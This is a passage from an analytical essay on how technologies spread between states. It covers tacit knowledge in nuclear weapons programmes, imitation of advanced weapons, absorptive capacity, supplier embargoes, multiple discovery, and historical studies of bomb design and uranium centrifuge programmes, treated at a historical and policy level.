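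MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer simulations did not replace the judgement they had acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their designs tested. Dennis reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War only about 50 people had reached that level. Designers who wanted testing to continue had an interest in saying simulations were not enough, but the minority who favoured a test ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. The interviews are weaker evidence about a country's first bomb, since most interviewees had worked only on advanced designs.

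Some of the knowledge the later programmes lacked may not have been tacit. A physicist who knows no metallurgy can learn some of it from a textbook or hire a metallurgist. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical record suggests that tacit knowledge was missing too, but they call this conclusion tentative because the historians they relied on had not been looking for the difference between tacit knowledge and knowledge that was merely unfamiliar.

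A skill that only a few dozen people have can also die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the world would in a limited sense have "uninvented" it. Later designers would still have the documents and know that such weapons had worked, which would save them much doubt, but they would have to relearn many of the practical skills.

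Dennis thinks that missing tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme without stopping it. The programme fails more often in the early stages, costs more and takes longer. This seems the safest conclusion, though nobody has shown how many years the lack of skill adds. The Soviet and British programmes took only one or two years longer than the original, so the plans helped much less than one might expect, but a determined state could make up for what they left out.

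### Has imitation become harder?

Some scholars think that imitation has become more difficult since the first atomic bombs were built in the 1940s. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that a state can no longer save time or money by imitating the most advanced weapons.

Gilli and Gilli argue that the best weapons have become much harder to match because weapons have grown far more complex since the second industrial revolution, the spread of steel, electricity and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. This complexity changed how weapons are produced, and a country now needs a much more demanding industrial base to make them. Many scholars of international relations assume that a rising state has an "advantage of backwardness", because it can use the leading countries' research without paying for it. Some add that globalisation, better communications and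 components with both civilian and military uses have made catching up easier still. Gilli and Gilli reply that both views ignore the growth in complexity. In their view, the difficulty it adds outweighs the help from globalisation and communications.

Complexity can grow faster than the number of parts because parts affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 1,000 parts form 499,500. Most of those pairs don't interact in a real machine, but each pair that does makes it riskier to change either part. Stolen drawings show the arrangement that finally worked, but usually not the failed versions from which the designers learned what to avoid.

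Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rivalries. HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship armed almost entirely with large guns, made earlier battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later, by 1909. The modern case is China's effort to match American stealth fighters, whose shapes and coatings make them hard for radar to detect. The American F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed twelve years later, in 2017.

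Gilli and Gilli's article led to exchanges in the journal that published it (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2019) and in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019), Robert Farley, an American political scientist, objected that the Dreadnought and stealth differ in more than their date, because the Dreadnought combined existing technologies while stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship before Britain but built more slowly. Farley considers precision-guided weapons a better modern comparison, since they also combine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them more effectively than stealth.

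Gilli and Gilli defended the comparison in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). In the second part of their reply, also in The Diplomat, they pointed out that much of the knowledge behind stealth had long been public. The underlying physics dates from the nineteenth century, a Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, and American engineering professors have published on the subject since the 1980s. Russia and China also examined an F-117, a US stealth aircraft lost over Serbia in the 1990s, and China has spied on American stealth programmes since the 2000s. Yet in 2019 there was still no other country that matched the United States in stealth.

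This is good evidence that published principles, a specimen and stolen information were not enough to produce an equal aircraft quickly. But it does not fully answer Farley. A test of whether imitation has become harder over time should compare products that were similarly new in their day, and two cases from opposite ends of a century cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effect of new research. China in the 1990s was also much poorer relative to the United States than Germany had been relative to Britain. If Farley is right about precision-guided weapons, imitation has not become equally hard for everything.

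China has since shown that it can build stealth fighters. It has built the J-20 in large numbers, and in November 2024 it publicly displayed a second type, the J-35A. The first J-20s used Russian engines, which China later replaced with its own. Engines are hard to copy because their hottest parts depend on production methods that are largely hidden in the finished engine. But Gilli and Gilli's claim concerns the performance of the best weapons, and outsiders cannot easily measure how visible a J-20 is to radar or how long its engines last. A twelve-year lag is long, though a somewhat inferior stealth fighter may be good enough for a rival's purposes.

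### Building skill into equipment

Manufacturers can also reduce the need for skill by building it into a machine. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of making many copies of a piece of DNA. At first, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", someone with the training and experience to make PCR work. Later, manufacturers standardised the process and sold machines for it. A laboratory still needs people who know how to use its machine, but they don't have to have studied under Kary Mullis, who invented PCR.

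Sociologists call a technology "black-boxed" when its users can ignore what goes on inside. Particle accelerators have become black boxes. Physicists who tried to build a cyclotron in the 1930s needed one of Lawrence's students, but a company today can buy a more advanced accelerator for industrial work. By the mid-1990s a buyer could also get, at moderate cost, a computer as fast as those in the American weapons laboratories of the early 1970s. The tacit knowledge a task requires therefore depends on when it is attempted, and the experience of the 1940s may exaggerate the difficulty for somebody starting now.

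Iraq's nuclear weapons programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. It had plenty of money and bought much of its specialised equipment from Western companies, but it had not produced a weapon by the Gulf War of 1991. Part of the reason was an Israeli air raid in 1981 that disabled a reactor and pushed the programme towards a harder way of producing nuclear material. International inspectors who examined the programme after the war also found a shortage of skilled people, and MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the Iraqis needed time to learn to use what they had bought. Companies that make PCR machines have good reason to make them easy to use and to train their customers, because thousands of laboratories use the machines for the same standard job. A secret weapons programme, by contrast, has to combine equipment from many suppliers and cannot tell them what the equipment is for.

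## What does it take to use a technology one cannot make?

An adopter has to learn to use what it has bought, as Iraq had to with its imported nuclear equipment. It may also have to change its habits and find a steady supply of parts. How quickly an organisation learns depends a good deal on what it already knows.

### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability comes mainly from related knowledge the firm already has. They drew partly on the psychological finding that people learn new things by connecting them to what they already know. In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with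 LISP. Personal computers likewise spread faster at first among people and firms that had already used larger computers.

A firm cannot rely on one or two experts to follow outside developments, because their colleagues also have to know enough to understand what the experts tell them. Hiring more experts helps only slowly, since newcomers need time to learn the firm's products, its routines and who knows what, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

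A firm that stops learning about a fast-moving field may never get back into it, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". Such a firm tends not to notice the advances that would show the field had become valuable. Even if it does notice them, catching up has become more expensive by then.

Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn from other people's research, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. They tested this with data on 318 American manufacturing firms from 1975 to 1977 and a survey in which research managers rated the importance of different sciences on a seven-point scale. They treated basic sciences such as physics as harder to absorb than applied ones such as metallurgy, which are closer to a firm's immediate needs. For each extra point in a science's rating, research spending was higher by about 0.19 percent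 of sales if the science was basic and lower by about 0.08 percent of sales if it was applied.

This fits the theory, but Cohen and Levinthal did not directly measure how hard the knowledge was to learn, and firms that depend on physics may have other reasons to spend heavily on research. The result concerns firms that develop their own products, and a firm that only wants to use someone else's probably needs less knowledge.

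### Money and organisational change

Armed forces need money as well as knowledge to use a new weapon, and they may have to reorganise themselves around it. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), predicts that a military innovation will spread slowly if it costs a great deal, or if a force has to make large changes in recruiting, training or operations to use it. Horowitz uses "adopt" to mean taking up a new way of fighting by any route, including building one's own equipment.

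Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation. A state can spread the cost over many years, and even a crude weapon will matter. Suicide bombing costs little but is hard for an established organisation to adopt. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* uses this difficulty to explain why al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did. The older groups had methods that had worked for them and, in his view, more people who could block a change.

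Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum on international security, objected that Horowitz measured a group's flexibility by its age. They thought its size would better fit the management research behind the theory. The theory is hard to test without a reliable measure of flexibility. The IRA may also have had reasons unrelated to its organisation, such as fear of losing popular support.

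Absorptive capacity and adoption-capacity theory can lead to opposite predictions. Experience with an older technology helps an organisation understand a related new one, but it also leaves the organisation with habits and equipment it may be reluctant to give up. Horowitz argues that Germany gained on Britain after HMS Dreadnought appeared partly because it did not have to remake or abandon a large fleet of older battleships.

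### Why so few countries have aircraft carriers

An aircraft carrier takes a lot of money and organisation to use. Between the world wars, only the United States, Britain and Japan brought large fleet carriers into effective service. A carrier needs pilots who can land on a moving deck, crews who can refuel and rearm aircraft in a small space, and other ships to protect it. The Atlantic Council's *A thought experiment in bureaucratic rivalries, foregone technologies, and alternative histories* notes that training the pilots and crews is difficult and costly, and that repairs take a long time. The American carrier USS Eisenhower spent two years in a shipyard. A navy that always wants a carrier at sea therefore has to pay for more than one.

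Even navies that could build carriers differed in how well they used them. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) examines why carrier aviation succeeded in the US Navy and did less well in the Royal Navy. Britain had started first, completing a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But from that year until 1939 the Royal Air Force had at least partial control of the navy's aircraft and aircrew, while American naval officers ran their own air arm. In the 1920s, crews on the USS Langley, an experimental carrier, learned to park aircraft at the front of the deck while others landed behind a barrier. With its new methods, the Langley went from operating about a dozen aircraft to around forty. British crews usually took each aircraft below before the next one landed.

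Thailand's experience shows that a country can buy an aircraft carrier and still fail to keep jets flying from it. Thailand ordered a small carrier from Spain, and the ship entered service in 1997 with second-hand Harrier jets. Within a few years most of the Harriers could not fly for lack of spare parts, and the navy retired them in 2006. It kept the ship, mainly for helicopters and disaster relief. The Asian financial crisis began in the year the ship arrived, so we cannot easily tell how much of the failure was due to a shortage of money and how much to the difficulty of running a carrier.

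Most countries without aircraft carriers have found it more sensible to buy submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten other countries' carriers, and allies of the United States can rely on American carriers. Horowitz therefore does not count every country without a carrier as having failed to adopt the technology. The small number of carrier navies shows that few states think carriers are worth the expense and reorganisation, but we can't infer from it how many could manage it if they had to.

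### Technologies arrive sooner, but the gap in use has grown

Carriers are an extreme case. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers more ordinary technologies. It measures how late 25 technologies reached 139 countries and how much each country went on to use them. The technologies range from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, which the paper dates to 1983.

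For each country they plotted the use of a technology against time, for example the number of telephone lines relative to national income. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, rising steeply at first and then bending towards a steadier trend. They differ in how far to the right they lie, which reflects a later start, and in how high they lie, which reflects heavier or lighter use. In simplified form, leaving out terms for output per worker and for trends that a group of countries has in common, the equation is:

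log(use) = a + log(income) + b × t + c × log(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, the number of years the technology took to arrive. The last term rises quickly just after arrival and slowly later, which gives the curve its bend. Comin and Mestieri could therefore estimate the lag from the shape of a country's curve, without knowing when the country installed its first telephone. If the curve was still bending sharply in a given year, telephones had arrived recently. They calculated the intensity of use from the height of the curve, a, after correcting for the lag, and expressed it relative to the average for a group of Western countries that includes Japan.

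| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years | Average intensity of use (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

These averages include the Western countries, and the trends are clearer when the two groups are separated. For a technology invented in 1820, the fitted lag was about 42 years longer outside the West than in it. For one invented in 1983, it was only about three years longer. But the gap in intensity of use widened. Intensity outside the West was about 55 percent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820, and about 24 percent for one invented in 1983. The intensity figure is an index, and a one percent difference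 in it corresponds to a difference of roughly four percent in the number of machines or their output, so the gaps in actual quantities are much larger than they appear in the table.

The finding about lags is firmer than the one about intensity. The year of invention explains about 40 percent of the variation in lags outside the West, but only 11 percent of the variation in intensity. The decline in intensity may also have come largely in one step around 1860, though a steady decline fits the data slightly better. The method produced estimates that were both plausible and precise for only 65 percent of country-technology pairs. The study's income comparison also ends in 2000, before mobile phones became common in poor countries, so the newest technologies had had little time to spread.

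Grubler found something similar for cars. The United States began to adopt them rapidly around 1910 and had almost 600 per thousand people by the 1990s. Britain, where he dates the start of rapid adoption to 1930, had about 400, and Japan, which started in the 1950s, had about 300. Cars spread faster in countries that adopted them later, but ownership tended to level off at a lower density. Since Britain and Japan are rich, poverty cannot be the only reason later adopters use a technology less.

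Light use seems to have large economic effects. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their adoption trends into a model of economic growth, the trends produced about three quarters of the increase in this income gap. In the model, the income gap would have grown almost not at all by 2000 if the gap in intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level. But they do not try to explain why poorer countries use technologies less. They mention possible causes such as poor roads, lack of credit and interest groups that block a technology, and some of these might also hold back income directly.

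### What the supplier can withhold

An adopter can also depend on the company or state that supplied the technology. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, notes that the costs of adopting a technology, especially the cost of learning it, come mostly at the start and that the adopter cannot recover them. An air force that has retrained its pilots and mechanics for one aircraft would have to pay for much of that training again to switch to another, so its supplier can ask for a higher price or for political concessions.

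Suppliers normally want their customers to succeed. In the nineteenth century, British makers of textile machinery helped Norway's textile industry grow by training its workers. But a supplier that provides training, spare parts, ammunition or software updates can stop providing them. How soon the customer feels the loss depends on what it has in stock and what it can repair. A customer that uses an AI model over the internet has no stock, so the model's owner can cut off access immediately.

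Iran kept using its F-14 Tomcat fighters after the United States stopped supporting them. Before the 1979 revolution, the United States had delivered 79 of these advanced planes and more than 200 long-range Phoenix missiles. American technicians left after the revolution, and the United States stopped supplying parts after the seizure of its embassy in Tehran. The new government also purged many air force officers. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, many outsiders expected the F-14s to be nearly useless.

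Iran kept some of its F-14s flying throughout the eight-year war with Iraq by taking parts from others, smuggling parts in and learning to make some itself. American training before 1979 had given it mechanics who knew the aircraft, and its large order had given it plenty of airframes to strip. The number that could fly at once is uncertain. American estimates during the war were often below twenty, while later accounts based on interviews with Iranian airmen describe a larger force and credit it with more than a hundred aerial victories. These claims are difficult to check, and the airmen had reason to present their record well. After retiring the F-14 in 2006, the United States shredded many of its own to keep parts from reaching Iran. The American cut-off of parts greatly reduced Iran's fleet, but a few of the aircraft were still flying in the early 2020s.

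When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, it had received only five of the 14 Super Étendard jets it had ordered from France and only five air-launched Exocets, the anti-ship missiles the jets were meant to carry. France stopped further deliveries. Argentine technicians had to finish making the missiles work with the aircraft, though by later accounts a French team that had stayed in the country helped repair faulty launchers. The technicians stripped one jet for parts and kept the other four flying.

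Despite the embargo, Argentina could still use the missiles it already had. On 4 May its pilots fired two and hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield, and on 25 May they fired two more and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a cargo ship carrying most of the British force's heavy helicopters. Both ships later sank. The fifth missile missed on 30 May, and Argentina had no air-launched Exocets left. Its forces then took ship-launched Exocets from a warship and fired them from an improvised launcher on a trailer, damaging HMS Glamorgan on 12 June. Britain meanwhile worked hard to stop Argentina from getting more air-launched missiles through other countries. With another dozen, Argentina might have done far more damage.

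The embargo on Argentina worked within two months because a missile can be fired only once. Aircraft wear out gradually, and Iran could repair one F-14 with parts from another. Embargoes therefore work best against customers that have few reserves and need a steady supply.

### Simpler operation

Designers can build some of the skill users would otherwise need into a product, as the makers of PCR machines did. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation entirely contained in a piece of equipment to spread faster than one that requires expertise from its users. They considered faster spread one of the likely benefits of "user friendly" computers.

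In the 1980s the Central Intelligence Agency supplied Afghan fighters with two portable anti-aircraft missiles that required different amounts of skill. The operator of the British Blowpipe had to steer the missile all the way to the aircraft with a small thumb joystick. This took a lot of practice, and the Afghans achieved little with the weapon. The American Stinger, which they received in 1986, homed on heat. The operator still had to identify a target, wait for the signal that the seeker had found it and aim ahead of it, but he could take cover after firing. The American army estimated that about four in five of the Stingers the Afghans fired hit their targets, a figure some historians consider much too high. Even so, the Stinger was clearly more useful to people with only a few weeks' training.

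A technology that is easier to operate may be harder to keep working without the supplier's help. A Stinger missile's seeker replaces the skill a Blowpipe operator needs to steer with a joystick, but the seeker is far harder to build or repair than the joystick. The Stinger also needs a special battery that deteriorates in storage.

### Does wide adoption matter more than being first?

Some scholars think a country can gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this is how industrial revolutions have changed the balance of power. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use and which keep improving. Ding thinks these matter more to a country's rise than dominating new, fast-growing industries, which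 many earlier scholars emphasized. In his view, the benefits of general-purpose technologies take decades to appear and go mainly to the country that spreads them across its whole economy. To do that, a country needs large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

Ding's main evidence comes from three historical cases. In the first industrial revolution, Britain had many mechanics who could build, install and adjust machinery, while France arguably had better scientific institutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the American use of machine tools and interchangeable parts in many industries, and to schools that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japanese firms overtook American ones in semiconductor sales,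 and many people expected Japan to become the leading economy. It did not, and Ding points out that American businesses used computers more widely and that American universities trained more software engineers. He also found, in a statistical comparison of a larger group of countries, that those with better software engineering education tended to adopt computers faster.

The main objection to Ding's argument is that economic success may cause wide adoption as much as it results from it. The United States of 1900 also had a larger population than Britain, a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources. Japan's slow growth after 1990 followed a collapse in share and property prices, and its workforce soon began to shrink. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of adoption from these other influences. Comin and Mestieri's measurements support Ding somewhat, because they cover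 many more countries and also link heavy use with higher income. But they don't explain why use differs, so they can't show whether heavy use raised incomes or higher incomes led to heavy use.

Ding's argument is also about economic power over several decades. The United States gained an enormous military advantage from the first atomic bombs in 1945, when no other country had any. For a technology like that, a lead of a few years may matter more than how widely the economy uses it.

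## When do others invent the same thing on their own?

How long an inventor keeps a lead depends partly on how soon others reach the same result through their own research. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each developed a jet engine in the 1930s, and Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more parties reach the same result separately.

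### Lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of independent invention in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They argued that inventors mostly combine things that already exist, so once people had both boats and steam engines, somebody was bound to build a steamboat. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton similarly held that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Merton had examined more than 260 cases by 1961. According to (Roughly) Daily, he also pointed out that people had repeatedly discovered the phenomenon of multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

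Merton believed that such lists were too short because a scientist who sees a rival's result in print usually drops the work and never makes the second discovery. This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to disprove, because he could say of any discovery made only once that others would have made it a little later.

Critics have objected that many of the listed discoveries were not independent or not the same. Oxygen, for example, is often credited to Carl Wilhelm Scheele in Sweden, Joseph Priestley in England and Antoine Lavoisier in France. But Priestley described his new gas to Lavoisier over dinner in Paris in 1774, so Lavoisier's work was not entirely independent. The two men also drew different conclusions about the gas. Priestley thought it was ordinary air with something removed, while Lavoisier came to recognise it as an element.

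The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that a broad name can cover several different inventions. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, for example, both applied for patents on an integrated circuit in 1959. Kilby joined the parts of his circuit with fine wires that had to be attached by hand. Noyce joined his with metal laid down on the chip's surface, which was much better suited to mass production.

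For the spread of technology, whether one inventor learned from another matters more than whether their inventions differ. Britain's Firestreak was very different from the American Sidewinder, but it still gave Britain a heat-seeking missile.

We also can't tell from the lists how often multiple discovery happens, since nobody has counted the inventions made only once. The lists are weak evidence about less capable actors too, because most of the people on them, like Whittle and von Ohain, were well-trained specialists in the leading industrial countries of their day.

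### Can chance explain the pattern?

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that chance alone might produce many multiple discoveries. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples will have several people reaching for them and others will have none, even though all are equally easy to reach. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed the idea and tested it on a larger collection of cases.

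The model treats the number of successful inventors of a thing as following a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counting events when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance of success. If the average number of successful inventors is m, the probability that nobody invents the thing is e^−m, and the probability that exactly one party does is m·e^−m. The probability that at least two do is therefore 1 − e^−m − m·e^−m. A historian can list only things that somebody did invent, so we divide by the probability of at least one success:

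share made at least twice = (1 − e^−m − m·e^−m) / (1 − e^−m)

If m is 1, e^−m is about 0.368, and the share is 0.264 divided by 0.632, or about 42 percent. If m is 3, the share is 0.801 divided by 0.950, or about 84 percent.

| Average number of successful inventors (m) | Nobody invents it | One party invents it | Two or more invent it | Share of actual inventions made at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
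| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

We can estimate m from a list of only multiple discoveries, because in this model the number of threefold discoveries divided by the number of twofold ones equals m/3. Merton's collection had 179 twofold and 51 threefold cases, which gives an m of about 0.85. Simonton's 579 cases also suggested a value a little below one. At that level, multiple discovery is common, but about two fifths of possible inventions are never made. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with the view that inventions are far from inevitable.

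The model assumes that one party's success has no effect on anyone else's. In practice, news of a success makes some people give up and others start. The model also assumes the same m for every invention, although a lucrative problem, such as the telephone, attracts more people than an obscure one. Finally, it counts two successes thirty years apart the same as two in one week. It therefore leaves out the time between successes, which is the most important number for estimating how long a lead will last.

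### What does it help to know that a thing is possible?

In 1940 the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber described stimulus diffusion, in which learning that something exists prompts a person to invent it. Galileo's work on the telescope is an example. Ogburn and Thomas list him among the telescope's inventors, but he wrote in 1610 that he had begun work after hearing that a Dutchman had made one.

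Another example is the Cherokee writing system. Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith, knew that white Americans could communicate through marks on paper, but he could not read English. He began working on a script for Cherokee around 1809. By most accounts he first tried to give every word its own sign and gave up when there were too many to remember. He then noticed that the same syllables recurred in different words, and by 1821 he had a set of 86 signs, one for almost every syllable. He took some of the shapes from printed English but not their sounds, so the Cherokee sign that looks like a W stands for "la". English letters usually stand for single consonants or vowels, so Sequoyah had worked out the idea of using a sign for each syllable himself. The Cherokee were printing a newspaper in his script by 1828.

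Porcelain took Europeans much longer. They had imported it from China for centuries and had tried to imitate it, often by mixing clay with ground glass, which produced a softer material. Around 1708, the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus and the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger made hard porcelain in Saxony. A factory opened at Meissen in 1710. Its early recipe used alabaster where Chinese potters used a rock containing feldspar, which suggests that the Saxons did not have the Chinese recipe. A French missionary in China did not send home a detailed description of the Chinese method until 1712.

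Porcelain is a less clear case of independent invention than the Cherokee script, because the Saxons could handle the finished product. But a fired cup gives few clues about the raw clay or the heat of the kiln. The Chinese pieces mainly showed Tschirnhaus and Böttger what to make, a hard, white, translucent material, and let them check whether they had succeeded.

An inventor who keeps failing cannot easily tell whether the method is wrong or the goal is impossible. Knowing that the goal is possible gives inventors a reason to keep trying and sponsors a reason to keep paying. The Soviet bomb project had this advantage in addition to its stolen documents. But this knowledge does not include a method, and how much time it saves seems to depend on what else is available. Galileo could start with spectacle lenses already on sale, and he had a telescope within months. European potters knew for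 centuries that porcelain was possible before anyone in Europe found the right clay and learned to fire it hot enough.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the United States tested how far a few people could get with the published literature and the knowledge that an atomic bomb was possible. Four countries had nuclear weapons by the spring of 1964, and China was about to become the fifth. Officials wanted to know how many more might follow, so the weapons laboratory at Livermore began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the laboratory recruited three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, choosing them because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They had to produce a "credible weapon design" using only unclassified information.

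The physicists started in a university library, where they found a good deal of useful material in publications from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. When they wanted to run a test, they sent a written description through an intermediary to experienced bomb designers, who worked out what would have happened and sent back the result. One of the three, David Dobson, later said that their big advantage over the Manhattan Project's scientists was that "we knew it could work".

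They submitted a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. They were then sent to lecture on it at government agencies and laboratories without being told whether it would work. After their last talk, a Livermore weapons designer told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

That verdict came from people who knew the subject well, but nobody built the bomb. Livermore's own first two weapons had also looked good enough on paper to test, and they failed, though their designs were more adventurous. The team also had experts to calculate its test results. They did not offer advice, but the physicists could learn from their reliable answers which ideas to drop. A small country working alone would have had to carry out the tests itself, using its own equipment, and would have made mistakes along the way.

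A paper design also leaves most of the work undone. Somebody has to obtain the fissile material and make every part accurately, which was hard even for the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. The experiment supports this for designing a bomb, but it did not test the know-how needed to manufacture one.

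### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

Countries can also learn to produce fissile material. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how countries came to build the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or any materials that export controls could stop. He told MIT News that he had examined 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In his view, technology had stopped being a barrier by the end of the 1980s, because ordinary manufacturing could by then meet a centrifuge's requirements.

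About two thirds of the countries in the study did the work themselves, though accounts differ slightly on the exact number. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries obtained centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives 13 out of 20 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.

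The teams could be very small. In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission paid the company Union Carbide to find out how hard centrifuges were to develop. According to Kemp, quoted by the National Security Archive (2012), a team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and had a group of linked machines running within 15 months. Australia's programme began with two engineers and had between three and six researchers during its first three years. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites Kemp's estimate that countries developing simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average.

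The Union Carbide team drew on a centrifuge design that Gernot Zippe had brought to the United States. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project had given up on centrifuges because they kept breaking down. Soviet researchers and captured German and Austrian scientists, including Zippe, later solved the problem with a much simpler machine. Zippe described it to American officials in 1957 and then rebuilt it at the University of Virginia.

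In 1960, Union Carbide also estimated how long other countries would need to build a plant that could produce material for weapons. When it revised the estimates in 1964, it separated countries that had some technical knowledge of American work from those that had none.

| Type of country | Examples from 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with it |
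|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

These were forecasts for a whole plant, while Kemp's two years covered only the development of the centrifuge. They are still a rare attempt to quantify what a follower gains from an inventor's work. The company thought that some knowledge of the American programme would save an industrial country three years and an intermediate one about two. Knowing only that the Americans had succeeded would have saved less.

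### How independent were these programmes?

Kemp calls a programme independent if it had no foreign assistance. Independent invention is a slightly stricter standard, because it also means working without the original plans. Jenkins points out that the information needed to build a centrifuge had long been public, including the report that Zippe wrote in Virginia in 1960. A team working from that report was closer to copying a published design than to inventing one.

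The study is therefore better evidence about tacit knowledge than about invention. Small teams with published information but no experienced teacher seem to have learned the missing skills within a couple of years. This is surprising given Harry Collins's finding that nobody managed to copy the TEA laser from written sources alone. National programmes may have been more persistent, because a government can pay a team to keep working for two years while its machines break, whereas a university physicist who wants a laser for an experiment will probably give up sooner or buy one.

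Better plans did not always help. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Montgomery reports that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, did not explain the choice of materials and tolerances, and described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up its work on a simpler centrifuge to follow them, and Kemp estimates that it took six years to complete its design. That figure is not entirely comparable with the two-year average, because Pakistan was attempting a more complex machine with a weak industrial base. But it might well have done better with a less ambitious design that its engineers understood.

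### Counting the failures

A study that counts only successful programmes will make invention look easier than it is, an error known as survivorship bias. Lists of multiple discoveries are an extreme case, since they leave out everyone who tried and failed. The story of Meissen also omits most of the Europeans who spent years trying to make porcelain and produced nothing of value. Kemp did include countries that struggled, such as Libya, but he may have missed small programmes that failed early and in secret.

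Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that every dedicated nuclear weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten launched since then had succeeded. The later projects had more information and better tools, so technology was probably not their main obstacle.

Hymans's count is consistent with Kemp's, since a country can build centrifuges and still fail to produce a weapon. Both counts suggest that organising the work is now the harder part. Kemp told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq were held back mainly by their own institutions. But the later projects also faced more foreign pressure. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iraq's facilities. Ten cases are too few to show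 how much institutions and foreign pressure each mattered.

### What this means for controls on supply

The United States tried early on to stop centrifuges from spreading by controlling who could buy them. In 1954 it barred a company in occupied Germany from selling some to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015), but Brazil had obtained several by 1960. By then American officials thought 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges themselves. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quoted Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee warning that new centrifuges had put weapons material within reach of many nations.

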